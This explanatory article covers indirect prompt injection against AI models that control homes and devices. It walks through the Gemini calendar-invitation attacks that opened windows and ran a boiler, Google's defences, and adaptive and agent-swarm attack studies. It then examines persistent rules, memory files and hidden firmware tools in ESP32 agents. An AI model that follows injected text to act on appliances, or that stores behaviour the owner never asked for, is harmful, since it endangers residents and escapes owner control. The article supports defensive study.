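The method grades financial, operational, safety and privacy impact separately, from negligible to critical, and uses the worst grade as the overall one. Opening a window costs the owner nothing directly, so the financial impact is negligible. The operational grade depends on how hard the action is to reverse, and it is minor because the owner can close the window. The safety grade includes what could happen while the window is open, and the researchers graded it severe because a burglar could climb in. They graded the privacy impact critical because somebody could photograph the resident through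 the open window.

A matrix then combines the two results, and "very likely" with "critical" gives the window a critical risk. This rating depends on the privacy grade, which is debatable because people can also take photographs through closed glass. On safety alone, the window would rate one step lower, at very high. The boiler rates high because its worst grade is moderate, for safety. The researchers' scale lists a running boiler as an example of a moderate safety impact and an open window as an example of a severe one, so these grades come from the definitions. The researchers did not examine what that particular boiler could do if it ran unattended.

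Nassi and colleagues report that 73 per cent of the threats carry a high to critical risk, but in their list ten of the 14 threats do, or 71 per cent. The published figure probably comes from counting the rows of their summary table, where video streaming appears twice, which gives 11 of 15.

The last column of scores assumes a combination of safeguards. Agents would not share their context, fixed rules would screen their inputs and outputs, and the assistant would need the user's confirmation for chains of tool calls and for actions prompted by outside data. The software would also run a request twice, once with the outside data and once without. A question about the week's meetings shouldn't produce a command to a window, so the assistant would ask the owner before going on if the command appeared only when the invitation was included.

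With these safeguards, the average is 1.17, which counts as "unlikely". The window falls to medium risk, the boiler and lights fall to low, and no scenario stays above medium. The researchers were judging their own proposals, and they did not build the safeguards or measure Google's. "Unlikely" ends at 1.2, so one more point on any factor would raise the average to 1.33 and return the window to high risk.

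### Google's layers of defence

The researchers reported their findings to Google on 22 February 2025 and met the company by video on 6 March. Google asked for 90 days to develop and deploy defences. Its *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025), published on 13 June, describes five layers of defence around a model that Google had also trained to resist such attacks. For the training, Google DeepMind (2025) had built an automated system that constantly attacked Gemini to find its weaknesses.

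Content classifiers, which are separate machine-learning models, scan emails, files and other material for malicious instructions and remove what they detect before Gemini answers. If a hostile invitation gets past them, Gemini still receives reminders, placed around the fetched text, to do the user's task and ignore other instructions, a technique Google calls "security thought reinforcement". Another layer blocks external images and removes suspicious links, which helps prevent data theft but does not protect a boiler from being misused. A confirmation system asks the user before certain risky actions, such as deleting a calendar event, and a notification tells the user when Gemini has blocked something.

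The classifiers, reminders and special training all depend on a model classifying text correctly, so new wording may get past them. Asking the user to confirm an action can work even when the model has been fooled, provided that software outside the model triggers the request. Confirmation is also the defense most directly relevant to appliances. In its reply to the study, Google reported that it had extended confirmations to device control and to actions that span applications.

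Google also reran the researchers' prompts, with many variations, and reported that its defences held. The company was testing its own product and has an interest in the result. In its reply, Google called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks on a working service. Nassi and colleagues say only that the layers of defence were ineffective or not yet in place when they ran their experiments, so the study can't show which layer would have stopped the invitation.

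*Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) reports that by April 2026 Google had put its fixed rules under a central policy engine. These include rules on which tool calls may follow one another, much as Nassi and colleagues had recommended. Staff can change a rule through a configuration update, which is faster than retraining a model. Google also generates variants of each newly discovered attack, using some to retrain its classifiers and others to test them.

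### Attacks outside the laboratory

People other than researchers also plant instructions for AI systems in web pages. Google reported in April 2026 that it had searched Common Crawl, an archive whose monthly snapshots each hold two to three billion web pages, for phrases typical of such instructions. It used Gemini to classify the matches, then checked the remaining cases by hand. Many early matches were articles about prompt injection. Most of the real attempts were pranks, requests to add something to AI summaries, promotions for a business, or text meant to keep AI agents away. A few tried to steal data or delete files, and Google considered them crude.

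There are also signs of more serious intent. Google's count of malicious cases rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports Google's results alongside those of the security company Forcepoint, which found hidden instructions for fraudulent payments, including one with every detail of a PayPal transaction. Neither company found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, although Forcepoint noticed the same templates on several websites. In July, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that another company, Zscaler, had found sites with hidden text intended to make AI agents send cryptocurrency. *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* (Walsh, 2026) reports that white text on a white background, an old trick for manipulating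 search engines, has also appeared in a US court filing.

People outside laboratories do hide instructions for AI systems, but mostly for money, web traffic or amusement. None of these reports describes an attack on a household appliance, and a criminal who wants money from thousands of strangers has little reason to turn on their boilers.

The web scan would have missed the more plausible household attacker, though, because Common Crawl doesn't contain private emails or calendars and omits most social media. A former partner who wants to frighten one person would send one invitation to one address, and it would never appear in the archive. The chance that a given household receives such an invitation is probably very small today. The risk method's "very likely" is not an estimate of that chance, and the web scan provides little evidence about it. Google expects attacks to grow in number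 and sophistication, because assistants can now do more and attackers have begun to automate their work.

### Whether the owner can undo the damage

The effects in the study were easy to reverse. For the lights, this keeps the harm small, because the owner can switch them off and loses only a little electricity. An open window is also easy to close, but closing it doesn't recover anything stolen while it was open. Nassi and colleagues noted that an owner who is away may take hours or days to discover that the boiler or lights are on.

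An owner can only reverse an action after finding out about it. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, ran a public competition in which participants hid instructions in material such as emails, code and web pages and tried to make AI agents take harmful actions. In 34 of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent's final reply also gave the user no sign of it. Across all 41, participants succeeded 8,648 times. An owner who hears an ordinary summary of the week's meetings would have no reason to check the windows. Nassi and colleagues suggested that assistants report every completed action and offer a button to reverse it, which would help only if the owner was awake and looking at the phone.

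### New attacks after the fixes

Google responded to the 2025 study, and the invitations that opened the windows may well no longer work. But attackers could still use calendar invitations to give Gemini instructions. The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026) reported in January that the security company Miggo had hidden an instruction in an event's description. When the user asked an innocent question about their schedule, Gemini copied details of private meetings into a new event. In many company calendars, the attacker could read that event. Google also fixed this flaw.

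In June, SafeBreach's *Gemini’s Secret Affair* (2026) disclosed an attack that got past Google's newer defences through notifications from WhatsApp, Slack and text messages. Its author, Or Yair, had also worked on the invitation study. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Google had patched the weakness and that there was no evidence anyone had used it in a real attack. The repairs are useful because each one closes a known route before criminals are known to have used it. They haven't fixed the underlying problem, which is that Gemini can confuse text with instructions, and Google doesn't claim that they have. Gavish wrote that indirect prompt injection is "not the kind of technical problem you “solve” and move on".

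Rerunning old attacks is a weak test of a defence, because an adaptive attacker can keep changing the wording until something works. Dziemian and colleagues ran a competition in which 464 participants attacked adaptively. They made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, in settings that included home automation, and succeeded against every model. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which action to aim for, so the researchers describe the results as an upper bound that doesn't indicate how often real attacks happen.

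Newer models are much better at resisting attacks written by people. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) report in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that attacks carried over from that competition succeed less than 1 per cent of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. They then replaced the human attackers with 16 AI agents, which worked in teams of two, shared notes and together had up to 320 tries at each of 100 scenarios. An attack succeeded if the model made a particular tool call, unrelated to the user's request, with almost exactly the right details.

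Gemini 4 Argon, the most resistant of the seven models tested, held out in 66 per cent of the scenarios, while the other six held out in 1 to 10 per cent. Within the first 150 tries, Argon resisted practically every attack by agents running on the weaker Gemini 3.8 Flash, but only 87 per cent of attacks by agents running on Argon itself. A defence that stops nearly every attack now may therefore fail when attackers get better models.

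This study is more relevant to homes than most because of the actions it tested. Many earlier tests checked whether a model would do something plainly malicious, such as stealing a password, which a model can refuse because it recognises the harm. Kurakin and colleagues deliberately used harmless actions from fields including lighting, thermostats and appliances. An instruction such as "Turn on the boiler" is harmless on most days, so a model can't tell from the wording alone that it should refuse. It has to refuse because the owner didn't ask for it.

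These figures overstate the danger to someone using Google's finished product, because the researchers switched off the defences outside the Gemini models. In a smaller comparison with those defences on, a different attacker succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios, using at most 25 tries in each. That comparison doesn't show how much the defences helped, because the tasks, the attacker and the number of tries also changed. The attacking agents also learned the result of every try. Someone who sends an invitation to a stranger usually gets no such feedback, but could practise on their own account, as Nassi and colleagues did, as long as Google didn't notice.

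The new results also weaken the reassuring score in the 2025 risk assessment. The assessment assumed that an attacker facing the proposed safeguards would need several months of preparation, a cluster of processors and doctoral-level expertise. Nobody has tested AI agents against that exact set of safeguards, but the estimate of several months seems too long now that agents can search automatically for text that works. If preparation took less than a month, the score would rise by one point, enough to return the open window to high risk.

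Households that use other products may have less protection. Three open models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, each resisted only 1 per cent of the scenarios. An owner who connects a home agent such as OpenClaw to one of them doesn't get Google's classifiers or confirmations. Kurakin and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't rely only on strengthening the model. In a home, the bridge and the appliance would then have to stop any harmful command the model has accepted.

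## What it means for a device to change its own software

In the 2025 invitation study, the window stayed open only until somebody closed it, because Gemini had sent one command and the window's controller stored nothing that would repeat it. Several agents for small chips now let a model make more lasting changes by saving notes, rules and short programs on the device. *ESP-Claw AI Agent Framework for IoT Devices* introduces one from Espressif, the maker of the widely used ESP32 microcontrollers, and uses the phrase "self-programming capability". That could mean that the chip replaces its own firmware, or only that it saves a five-line script to blink a lamp.

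### Six levels of change

The table starts with the most fleeting change and ends with the deepest. Flash is memory that keeps its contents without power.

| Change | Where the device keeps it | Survives a restart? | Who can write it | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single action (a relay switched on) | Nowhere, except in the present state of the relay | Usually not | Anyone whose command the bridge accepts | Send the opposite command or cut the power |
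| Setting (target temperature, Wi-Fi name) | Settings area of flash | Usually | The owner, through an app, web page or cable, and sometimes the model | Change it back or reset the settings |
| Memory or prompt text | Text file in flash, or a company's cloud | Yes | The owner, and often the model | Edit or delete the text |
| Stored rule or script | File in flash | Yes | The model, through a tool, or the owner | Delete it, stop any running copy and check what it left on |
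| Agent program | A hub's storage, or inside the firmware on a microcontroller | Yes | The owner or an updater | Reinstall a good version |
| Firmware image | Reserved area of flash | Yes | The maker's update system, someone with a cable, or a tool that installs updates | Install a good image, if the device still allows it |

A setting changes a value that existing code already uses, such as an oven's target temperature, while a stored rule adds behaviour that the manufacturer did not write. Text in a model's memory has no effect until software includes it in the model's input. After that, it can influence every later conversation, including ones about devices the owner bought after the model saved the note.

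On a home hub, an agent program such as OpenClaw can be separate from the firmware that starts the hub, so an owner may be able to update the agent without replacing the firmware. On the small chips in this section, the developer compiles the agent into the firmware, so replacing one means replacing the other.

Undoing a change at one level can leave changes at other levels in place. MimiClaw, an agent for the ESP32-S3 chip, has a command that replaces saved settings with the original ones, but the agent keeps its memory and scheduled jobs in a separate file system. The instructions for WireClaw, another ESP32 agent, use one command to install the firmware and another to upload the configuration and prompt files. An owner could reinstall a genuine copy of the firmware and still have an old rule on the chip, unless the installer also erased the stored files. In its guide to WireClaw, DroneBot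 Workshop recommends ticking the option that erases everything first.

### How ESP-Claw turns a chat into a program

ESP-Claw runs the agent on the chip, while the language model normally runs elsewhere. CNX Software's *Espressif Systems ESP-Claw framework builds local AI agents for ESP32 devices* (2026) introduced it to hobbyists in April. Elektor reported that ESP-Claw needs at least 8 megabytes of flash and 8 megabytes of added working memory, and advised readers to explore it rather than treat it as a finished platform for industrial control. An owner can ask in a chat app for a light to come on when a sensor detects someone, and the model writes the program.

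The model writes in Lua, a small scripting language that developers often build into larger programs. ESP-Claw's *cap_lua and Lua overview* describes the steps. The model responds to the owner's request by calling a tool named write_file with the text of the script, and the firmware saves that text in a folder on the chip. A second tool call starts the script. The Lua interpreter, which is already part of the firmware, then reads the script and calls ready-made functions that set pins or read sensors. Running the script doesn't change the firmware, much as running the code on a new web page doesn't change the browser.

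Once saved on the chip, the script can run without the model. ESP-Claw's event router compares each event, such as a button press, with a list of saved rules, and a matching rule can start a script directly. This is faster than sending a request to a distant server, costs nothing per use and works when the internet connection fails. By default, a script that the model starts in the background runs until something stops it. Owners can also ask for tasks that begin whenever the chip starts, so a single chat message can produce a program that restarts after every power cut. ESP-Claw's *First Interactions* suggests using such tasks for sensor monitoring.

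Some saved rules call the model again when they run. ESP-Claw's *Core modules overview* lists the actions a rule can take, which include running a script, sending a message, calling one of the chip's other functions and starting the agent again. According to the ESP-Claw home page, the device also calls the model automatically when an event matches no rule. A household that wants only fixed, local behaviour has to check what each rule does, because a saved rule may do little more than call the model.

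The many modules listed in ESP-Claw's *Lua extension modules* let a script switch pins on and off, vary the power to a motor or lamp, exchange data with another chip over a serial cable, read and write files, publish pages on the chip's web server and act as a Bluetooth keyboard. A script can also learn and transmit infrared signals. Many air conditioners and some heaters take commands from an infrared remote, so a script might operate an appliance that the owner never connected to the chip.

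The same documentation describes several restrictions. The firmware fixes its set of modules at startup, so a script cannot load a new hardware driver later. Scripts must be in approved folders. A shared registry blocks access to hardware that the board's software has not registered or that another script is using exclusively. When a script ends, the runtime stops the script's hardware and then releases it. No listed module installs firmware, so a script written by the model has no documented way to replace the firmware. However, one module lets scripts call any other capability that the developer has built in, which could include an updater.

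These restrictions stop scripts from interfering with one another or with the runtime, but they don't depend on what the owner has wired to a pin. The documentation's sample code for setting a pin requires two whole numbers and passes them to the chip's driver. The documentation also includes a warning to avoid pins that the chip needs for startup or memory, but this is advice to the script's writer, which here is usually the model.

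**Who can send ESP-Claw a message.** ESP-Claw's *cap_im_platform* supports Telegram, QQ, Feishu, WeChat and a chat page on the device itself. For Telegram, the owner creates a bot (an automated account) and gives the bot's access token to the chip. The chip repeatedly checks Telegram for new messages and passes each one, with the sender's identity attached, to the event router and usually from there to the model. Anyone who finds a Telegram bot's name can write to it. The documentation page describes a filter for duplicate messages and a size limit for attachments, but no list of approved senders. Another part of the program could use the sender's identity to check messages, but the page doesn't mention such a check.

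Related projects do describe a check on who sent a message. OpenClaw's *Security and access control* explains that, by default, most of OpenClaw's direct-message channels send a stranger a pairing code and don't process the message until the owner approves. The documentation for zclaw, another ESP32 agent, describes accepting messages only from a list of up to four chats. WireClaw asks for the owner's chat ID during setup, which gives it an address for alerts and could also be used to filter messages.

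As with the calendar invitations, a list of approved senders doesn't cover text that the model fetches at an approved sender's request. ESP-Claw can read and summarise web pages, and it can install what Espressif calls Skills from the cloud when the owner asks in chat. A Skill includes a document with instructions for using a capability, and activating the Skill adds that document to the conversation. If the owner asks for a weather Skill, the model reads instructions that somebody else wrote once it is activated.

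### Stored rules in WireClaw, text files in MimiClaw

WireClaw's model sets the values of a rule instead of writing a program. A rule consists of a sensor, a condition, a threshold and an action, with an optional second action for when the condition ends. In the developer's example, the owner asks for an orange light when the chip is hotter than 28 degrees and a cyan one when it cools. The model makes one tool call with those values, and the chip saves the rule in flash and checks the sensor every five seconds. WireClaw has only seven types of condition and six types of action, so a rule can do much less than a Lua script. Owners can read WireClaw rules on the device's web page without knowing how to program.

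The small vocabulary still allows some large effects. A rule can send text over a serial cable to another microcontroller, and the effect depends on that microcontroller's software. A rule can also enable, disable or delete other rules, so one bad rule might delete the rule that was supposed to switch the heater off.

Rules can form chains with delays between the steps, such as an alert, a change of light and then an automatic switch-off. WireClaw's developer tried 12 models on such chains and rated five as excellent and six as basic, noting that five of those six might misinterpret the delays. The last, the small Qwen 2.5 7B, failed because it left out steps and set wrong delays. Newer models would probably do better. But if an owner uses a small local model to save money, the model may write a wrong delay into the chain, which the chip could then repeat exactly for months.

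Supporters of stored rules say their main advantage is that a saved rule gives the same result each time, while a model might not. They also argue that a heater shouldn't depend on a remote server to turn off. These are good reasons not to have a model control a heater from minute to minute, but supporters are assuming that somebody checked the rule when the model wrote it. In the developer's examples, WireClaw creates the rule first and then describes it in a friendly sentence that may not match the values it saved.

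MimiClaw uses text files to store its personality (SOUL.md), facts about its owner (USER.md), long-term memories (MEMORY.md) and a list of tasks (HEARTBEAT.md). The default personality, which CNX Software printed in its February 2026 coverage of the project, is a few lines describing a friendly, concise and curious assistant. According to *Getting Started with MimicLaw*, a setup guide for version 0.1.0, the program loads the personality, user and memory files at startup. The model can edit the personality with its own file tool, and it saves memories without being asked.

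Anything that gets into those files can affect later conversations, much like the long-term memory poisoning in the Gemini study. The files can also make the agent act when nobody is talking to it. By default, the program checks HEARTBEAT.md every 30 minutes and prompts the model to carry out any unfinished tasks. The model can also schedule jobs for itself, and the chip keeps them through a restart. Each job is saved as a sentence, which the program sends to the model when the job is due. The model interprets the sentence afresh, so the action may be different if the owner has switched models since the job was scheduled.

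It is less clear how much hardware MimiClaw can control. CNX Software wrote that users could read temperatures and flip switches by chat. But the tools listed in MimiClaw's own description cover web search, the time and scheduling, and none switches a pin. Versions may differ, and a builder can add tools.

### A heater rule that outlasts the conversation

Suppose an owner has connected a two-kilowatt heater to a WireClaw board through a suitable relay, and types, "From now on, keep the heater on whenever the room is below 25 degrees." The model creates a rule that switches the heater's pin on when the room sensor reads below 25 and off when it reads above 25. The chip saves the rule and the conversation ends.

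The firmware is unchanged, so even a perfect signature check would find no difference, but the heater's behaviour has changed indefinitely. Even if the owner cancelled the model subscription, unplugged the router and restarted the board, the chip would still compare the temperature with 25 every few seconds.

The owner's sentence left out many details that a person in the room would probably have filled in, such as what to do when everybody goes on holiday or somebody leaves a window open. Under the rule as written, the heater in a draughty room that never reaches 25 degrees would run all day and use 48 kilowatt-hours.

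WireClaw's rules also don't quite carry out the instruction to keep the heater on. DroneBot Workshop says a rule fires once when its condition becomes true and resets when the condition ends. If the owner turns the heater off by chat at 22 degrees, the rule has already fired and won't fire again until the room has warmed past 25 and cooled down. In a cold house, that could leave the heater off for days. WireClaw's periodic rules would instead turn the heater back on against the owner's wishes. "Keep the heater on" doesn't specify which behavior the owner would prefer.

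The more dangerous error is a missing second action. Some of the developer's examples omit it, which is harmless when the rule only sends an alert. But a heater rule without a switch-off action turns the pin on at 24.9 degrees and leaves it on. Deleting a complete rule while the heater is on could have the same effect, because this removes the instruction to turn it off. Unless the software also resets the pin, the owner has to switch off the heater separately.

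WireClaw can take sensor readings from other programs over NATS, a messaging system that links devices on a network. In the developer's example, a newly registered room sensor shows 0.0 °C before any reading has arrived. If the rule engine treats that as a real temperature, the heater comes on immediately and stays on until another program reports that the room is warm. Any program allowed to publish on the sensor's channel can also supply the temperature, so someone could control the heater without sending the model a message.

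ESP-Claw would probably turn the same request into a saved Lua script and a task that starts the script after each restart. Stopping the script should also stop the hardware it was using, if the cleanup works as documented, but the startup task would run the script again after the next restart. MimiClaw could turn the request into a note that the model rereads every half hour, if the builder had added a tool for switching the heater.

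The rule contains no record of whether it came from the owner or a web page. If the owner finds the room too hot and turns off the heater at the wall, the rule stays on the chip and can run again the next time somebody turns the switch on. Even if the rule is deleted, a memory note that the owner "likes the room at 25" could remain, and a helpful model might later use it to write a new rule.

### Hiding a tool and forbidding its use

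The changes to the heater didn't need a tool that writes firmware, but some devices have one. xiaozhi-esp32 is an open-source project for voice devices built on ESP32 chips, including small robots. The chip offers its tools through MCP to a backend server, which connects them to the language model. A copy of the project's guide, *MCP IoT Control Usage*, lists a tool that downloads firmware from a web address, installs it and restarts the device.

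The guide divides tools into two groups. By default, the device gives the backend a list of everyday tools, such as those for volume, screen brightness and the camera. This list leaves out "user-only" tools, which include those for restarting the device, installing firmware and sending a screenshot to a web address. The backend can get these as well by setting one option in its request. The developers intend this option for a companion app with buttons that a person presses, and the guide says that the model must not use user-only tools on its own.

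The option to request the full list changes which tools are listed, but the guide describes no corresponding option, password or confirmation for calling a user-only tool. Its example call for restarting the device, a user-only action, has the same form as its example call for moving a robot forward. The companion document, *MCP (Model Context Protocol) Interaction Flow*, also describes hiding only as leaving tools out of the list. On this evidence, the device would carry out a user-only call from the backend even if the backend had never requested the full list.

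The model may still be unable to make the call, because it only writes a request and the backend decides what to send to the device. The backend could compare each request with the list of tools it gave the model and reject any other name. But it might forward whatever the model writes, so the ban depends on the backend enforcing it. The names of the hidden tools are in public documentation, which a model could have learned in training or could read in somebody's message. The code could also contain a check that the documents omit. *Interaction Flow* includes a notice that AI helped to write it and that developers should compare the details with the code.

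Hiding the firmware installer from the model's tool list makes the model unlikely to call it by mistake, for example after misunderstanding "update me on the weather". Hiding the tool offers much less protection against someone who knows its name, and none against someone who controls the backend, who can request the full list. To forbid the call, the device would have to distinguish a request that began with the model from one that began with a person pressing a button. Both arrive from the same backend over the same connection, so the device would need further evidence, such as a separate credential held by the app or a button press on the device itself.

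The general specification of the Model Context Protocol (2025) says that a person "should" always be able to refuse a tool call. In such standards, "should" marks a recommendation. The specification uses "must" for requirements, such as a server declaring that it has tools. A product can therefore follow the protocol's mandatory rules without giving anyone a chance to refuse.

### Can text rewrite firmware?

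Someone else's text can cause a model to rewrite a device's firmware only if the text reaches the model, the model can call a tool that writes firmware or run code that does so, and nothing outside the model stops the change before it takes effect. The conditions for changing stored rules have the same form, but many more products meet them.

| Product | How other people's text can reach the model | What the documentation lets the model write | Checks outside the model |
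|---|---|---|---|
| ESP-Claw | Chat messages, web pages, cloud Skills | Scripts, rules and memory, with no firmware module listed | Limits on folders, modules and shared hardware |
| WireClaw | Chat, network messages, text from attached devices | Rules and memory | A rule has to fit a fixed form |
| MimiClaw | Chat, web search results, programs on the home network | Personality, memory and scheduled jobs | None described for the saved text |
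| xiaozhi-esp32 | Nearby speech, possibly writing in a photograph | Firmware, if the backend forwards a hidden call | Whatever the backend and the update process enforce |

Text written by other people can reach the model in all four, although by different routes. WireClaw's main description mentions no web browsing, so an outsider would have to send it text through a chat, the local messaging network or an attached device.

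Stored behaviour and firmware differ in whether the model can write to them. In ESP-Claw, WireClaw and MimiClaw, the model can save something that changes what the device does later. MimiClaw's firmware can update itself over Wi-Fi, but the project's description doesn't list the updater among the model's tools. Of the four, only xiaozhi-esp32 documents a firmware installer as a tool, and the model's access to it depends on the backend.

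The checks in the table mostly concern form. WireClaw can refuse a malformed rule, and ESP-Claw can refuse a script outside the permitted folder, but neither documents a check on whether a heater should run all night. Another project, Animus, has limits in its firmware that no message from a model can change. In its example, the chip turns off a water pump after five seconds, whatever the model's instructions. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-15575* (2026), a record from Spain's cybersecurity institute, describes an ESP32 device whose updater did not verify where new firmware came from. If a model could reach an updater like that, it could install firmware from an unverified source.

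The argument also assumes that the model follows the hostile text. Most attempts in the public competition described earlier failed, and most attempts on these devices might too. But an attacker who wants to store a rule needs to succeed only once, on any day, whereas opening a window at a particular hour requires success at that hour.

The risk extends beyond hobbyist boards. In December 2025, Qu and two colleagues demonstrated in *Skynet Starter Kit* that one spoken or typed sentence could lead to full control of a Unitree humanoid robot.

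Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha (2026), in *From Prompt to Physical Actuation*, examined the missing check more systematically. They diagrammed a system in which a ground robot gets its plans from a cloud language model through a nearby server, and marked the six places where data crosses into or out of the system's protected parts. They checked each crossing against a standard list of threats, such as impersonation, tampering and denial of service. They treated the model's output as untrusted advice, so their analysis does not depend on that output being safe.

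They then traced three ways an outsider could make a robot move. In the first, a user's words become a plan and then a motor command, with no independent check of what the command means. In the second, the robot's vision software turns something in a camera image into text, and the model treats that text as an instruction. In the third, the cloud model's provider fetches outside material while the model is generating its answer. That material never passes through the robot owner's server before reaching the model, so a filter there could not remove it.

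Nagaraja and colleagues analyzed a design on paper. They based each route on at least one published attack, but they did not attack a robot or measure how often a route would succeed. They also left out attackers who start with privileged access and tampering with the model's supply chain, so their map is of little use for understanding someone who replaces the firmware directly. It fits the household agents fairly well, because the robot's server also stores session memory, a library of skills and the standing prompts. An attacker who changed any of these could influence later plans without touching the robot's firmware. If a hostile page came in through the provider's hidden web search, a household could filter every message entering its hub and still miss the page. The hub could first catch the result when the model's plan arrived, just before something in the house moved or heated up.

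## Physical harm and the limits built into hardware

If neither the hub nor the bridge stops a harmful command, the appliance receives it like any other, and the outcome depends on the machine's physical parts. Most appliances have some parts that limit what a command can do, because manufacturers already had to guard against stuck thermostats and cooks falling asleep before language models could control ovens.

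A hazard is something that can cause injury or damage, such as a hot element or a closing garage door. Severity is how bad the harm would be, and reversibility is how fully somebody can restore the earlier situation. In the calendar-invitation study, for example, closing the window would have reversed the command but not a burglary committed while it was open. Severity grades depend heavily on the scale, and on that study's scale an open window was more severe than a running boiler, so the table below describes the harm without scoring it.

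| What the device controls | Serious harm | What may remain after the owner reverses the command | Common physical limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas (hob, boiler) | Explosion, carbon monoxide poisoning | Injuries, structural damage | Valve that closes when the flame goes out |
| Heat (oven, heater) | Fire, burns | A fire that no longer needs the heater | Thermal cut-off |
| Moving parts (garage door, robot) | Crushing, falls | Injuries | Obstacle sensor, door switch, weak motor |
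| Lock | Burglary, assault, somebody shut in | Whatever an intruder did | Inside handle that works without power |
| Water (valve, washing machine) | Flooding, scalds | Soaked floors and ceilings | Float switch, mixing valve |
| Refrigeration | Spoiled food or medicine, food poisoning | The spoiled contents | Often only an alarm |
| Light | A fall in the dark | Usually nothing | Rarely needed |

The rows are ordered roughly from most to least severe, but the order depends on the household. For example, an unlocked door is far more dangerous for someone with a violent former partner than for most people.

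### When an ordinary command is dangerous

Heating an empty oven to 220 degrees wastes some electricity, but the same command can start a fire if a tea towel on the rack is touching the element. A range check would accept the command in both cases, because 220 is well within the oven's range. The temperature sensor may not prevent the fire, since it measures the air around it. The element reaches several hundred degrees while heating that air, and cotton touching it can catch fire long before the sensor reads 220.

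The danger of other commands also depends on the state of the house. Closing a garage door is dangerous only if something is under it, and switching off the heating is harmless in May but can kill a frail person in January. Unlike a person in the room, a language model depends on cameras or sensors for this information, and the appliance's firmware usually has even less of it.

### How interlocks work

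An interlock prevents a dangerous state whatever command the device receives, and the simplest interlocks contain no software. A thermal fuse is wired in series with the heating element, so the element's current has to pass through it. A pellet inside the fuse melts at a fixed temperature, and the contacts open permanently. Many heaters instead have a bimetal cut-out, a strip of two bonded metals that expand by different amounts when heated, so the strip bends and breaks the circuit. Either part still works if the firmware wrongly closes the heater's relay or the relay's contacts weld together.

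A thermal cut-off has to be set above the highest temperature the appliance reaches in normal use, or it would trip during an ordinary roast. It therefore protects against an oven that keeps getting hotter, but not against a tea towel left inside at 220 degrees, which is a normal roasting temperature.

When a microwave oven's door opens, switches in the latch cut power to the part that generates the microwaves. If those switches stick, another typically blows a fuse. A natural-language instruction therefore cannot make such an oven run with its door open. In many dishwashers, water leaking into the base tray lifts a float, which operates a switch that shuts off the water supply.

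A watchdog timer restarts the chip unless the program keeps resetting the timer. If the program crashes with the heater on, the restart can turn the heater off. But a program that correctly carries out a bad command keeps resetting the timer on schedule, so the watchdog does not restart the chip.

Some appliances use two chips. One handles Wi-Fi, messages and the display. The other, a safety controller, reads the door and temperature sensors and operates a second relay in series with the heater, so that current flows only when both relays are closed. The benefit depends on how separate the two chips are. If they share a temperature sensor, a fault in it can give both a false reading. If the networked chip can install firmware on the safety controller, an intruder who takes over the networked chip may be able to take over the safety controller too.

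Hobby projects vary more in their built-in protection. A finished heater plugged into a relay keeps its own cut-off, but a bare heating element wired to an ESP32 board has no interlock unless the builder adds one.

### What the appliance standards require

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes international standards for electrical equipment, has two series relevant to these designs. IEC 60335-1 gives the general safety requirements for household appliances, and other parts of the series cover particular kinds, such as ovens and room heaters. IEC 60730 covers automatic controls, such as the thermostats and door locks built into appliances.

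In IEC 60335-1, a "protective electronic circuit" is one that prevents a hazardous situation when something has gone wrong. To test an appliance, a laboratory creates faults, for example by disabling a thermostat. The appliance must not then emit flames, molten metal or dangerous amounts of poisonous or flammable gas. If it passes only because a protective electronic circuit acted, the laboratory repeats the test with a fault in that circuit as well. A manufacturer can therefore use electronics for protection, provided that the failure of one component does not remove that protection.

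Where protection depends on software, the software has to meet extra requirements. IEC 60730 divides control software into three classes:

- **Class A:** safety does not depend on the software, as in a room thermostat or a lighting control.
- **Class B:** the software prevents an unsafe state, for example by keeping a washing machine's door locked during a spin.
- **Class C:** the software prevents special hazards such as an explosion, as in the control of a gas burner.

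Class B software must detect faults such as corrupted memory or a clock running at the wrong speed, and respond safely. Class C requirements are stricter, and designers often meet them with two processing channels that check each other. IEC 60335-1 requires comparable measures in an appliance's protective software.

These measures were designed for accidental faults. When a stranger's command turns on an oven, the memory and clock are working correctly, so the self-tests detect no fault. The 2020 edition of IEC 60335-1 extended the standard to unauthorised access and software downloads, in an annex on appliances that communicate over public networks. The older tests still matter because they establish what the appliance will prevent even when every message it receives is wrong.

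IEC 60335-1 also has rules for remote operation. It defines this as control by a command that can be given out of sight of the appliance, including by sound, so a voice assistant in the next room qualifies. Before an appliance can accept such commands, someone must set a control on it to remote operation, and the appliance must show that it is in that mode. Its own controls take priority over remote ones. The user must also set how long the appliance will run, unless it stops at the end of a cycle or can run continuously without danger.

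The manual setting isn't required for appliances that can operate remotely without creating a hazard, which is why many ovens have a remote-start button and lamps don't. Somebody has to go to the oven to press the button, where they can see the tea towel, and a calendar invitation can't enable remote start without them. But what is in the oven can change after the button is pressed. The owner may press it at eight in the morning, and somebody else may store things in the oven at noon. Some ovens cancel remote start when the door opens, which deals with a towel put inside later but not with a plastic bag left on top.

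Accessories can bypass these limits. A smart plug, for example, lets people operate an ordinary heater remotely without modifying it. The part of the series on room heaters requires many portable models to carry a warning against using timers or separate remote controls that switch them on automatically, because a covered heater can start a fire. This warning applies to the two-kilowatt heater controlled by a WireClaw board, described earlier.

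### The robot vacuums of February 2026

Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, built an app to steer his new DJI Romo vacuum cleaner with a PlayStation controller. When the app contacted DJI's servers, roughly 7,000 vacuums responded, according to The Verge's original report, *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor*. He could drive them, watch and listen through their cameras and microphones, and see them map strangers' homes.

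Azdoufal extracted a security token that was supposed to prove he owned one vacuum, but according to Lichtenberg (2026), the servers treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 in 24 countries. The token was genuine, so authentication worked, but authorization failed because nothing limited the token to his own device.

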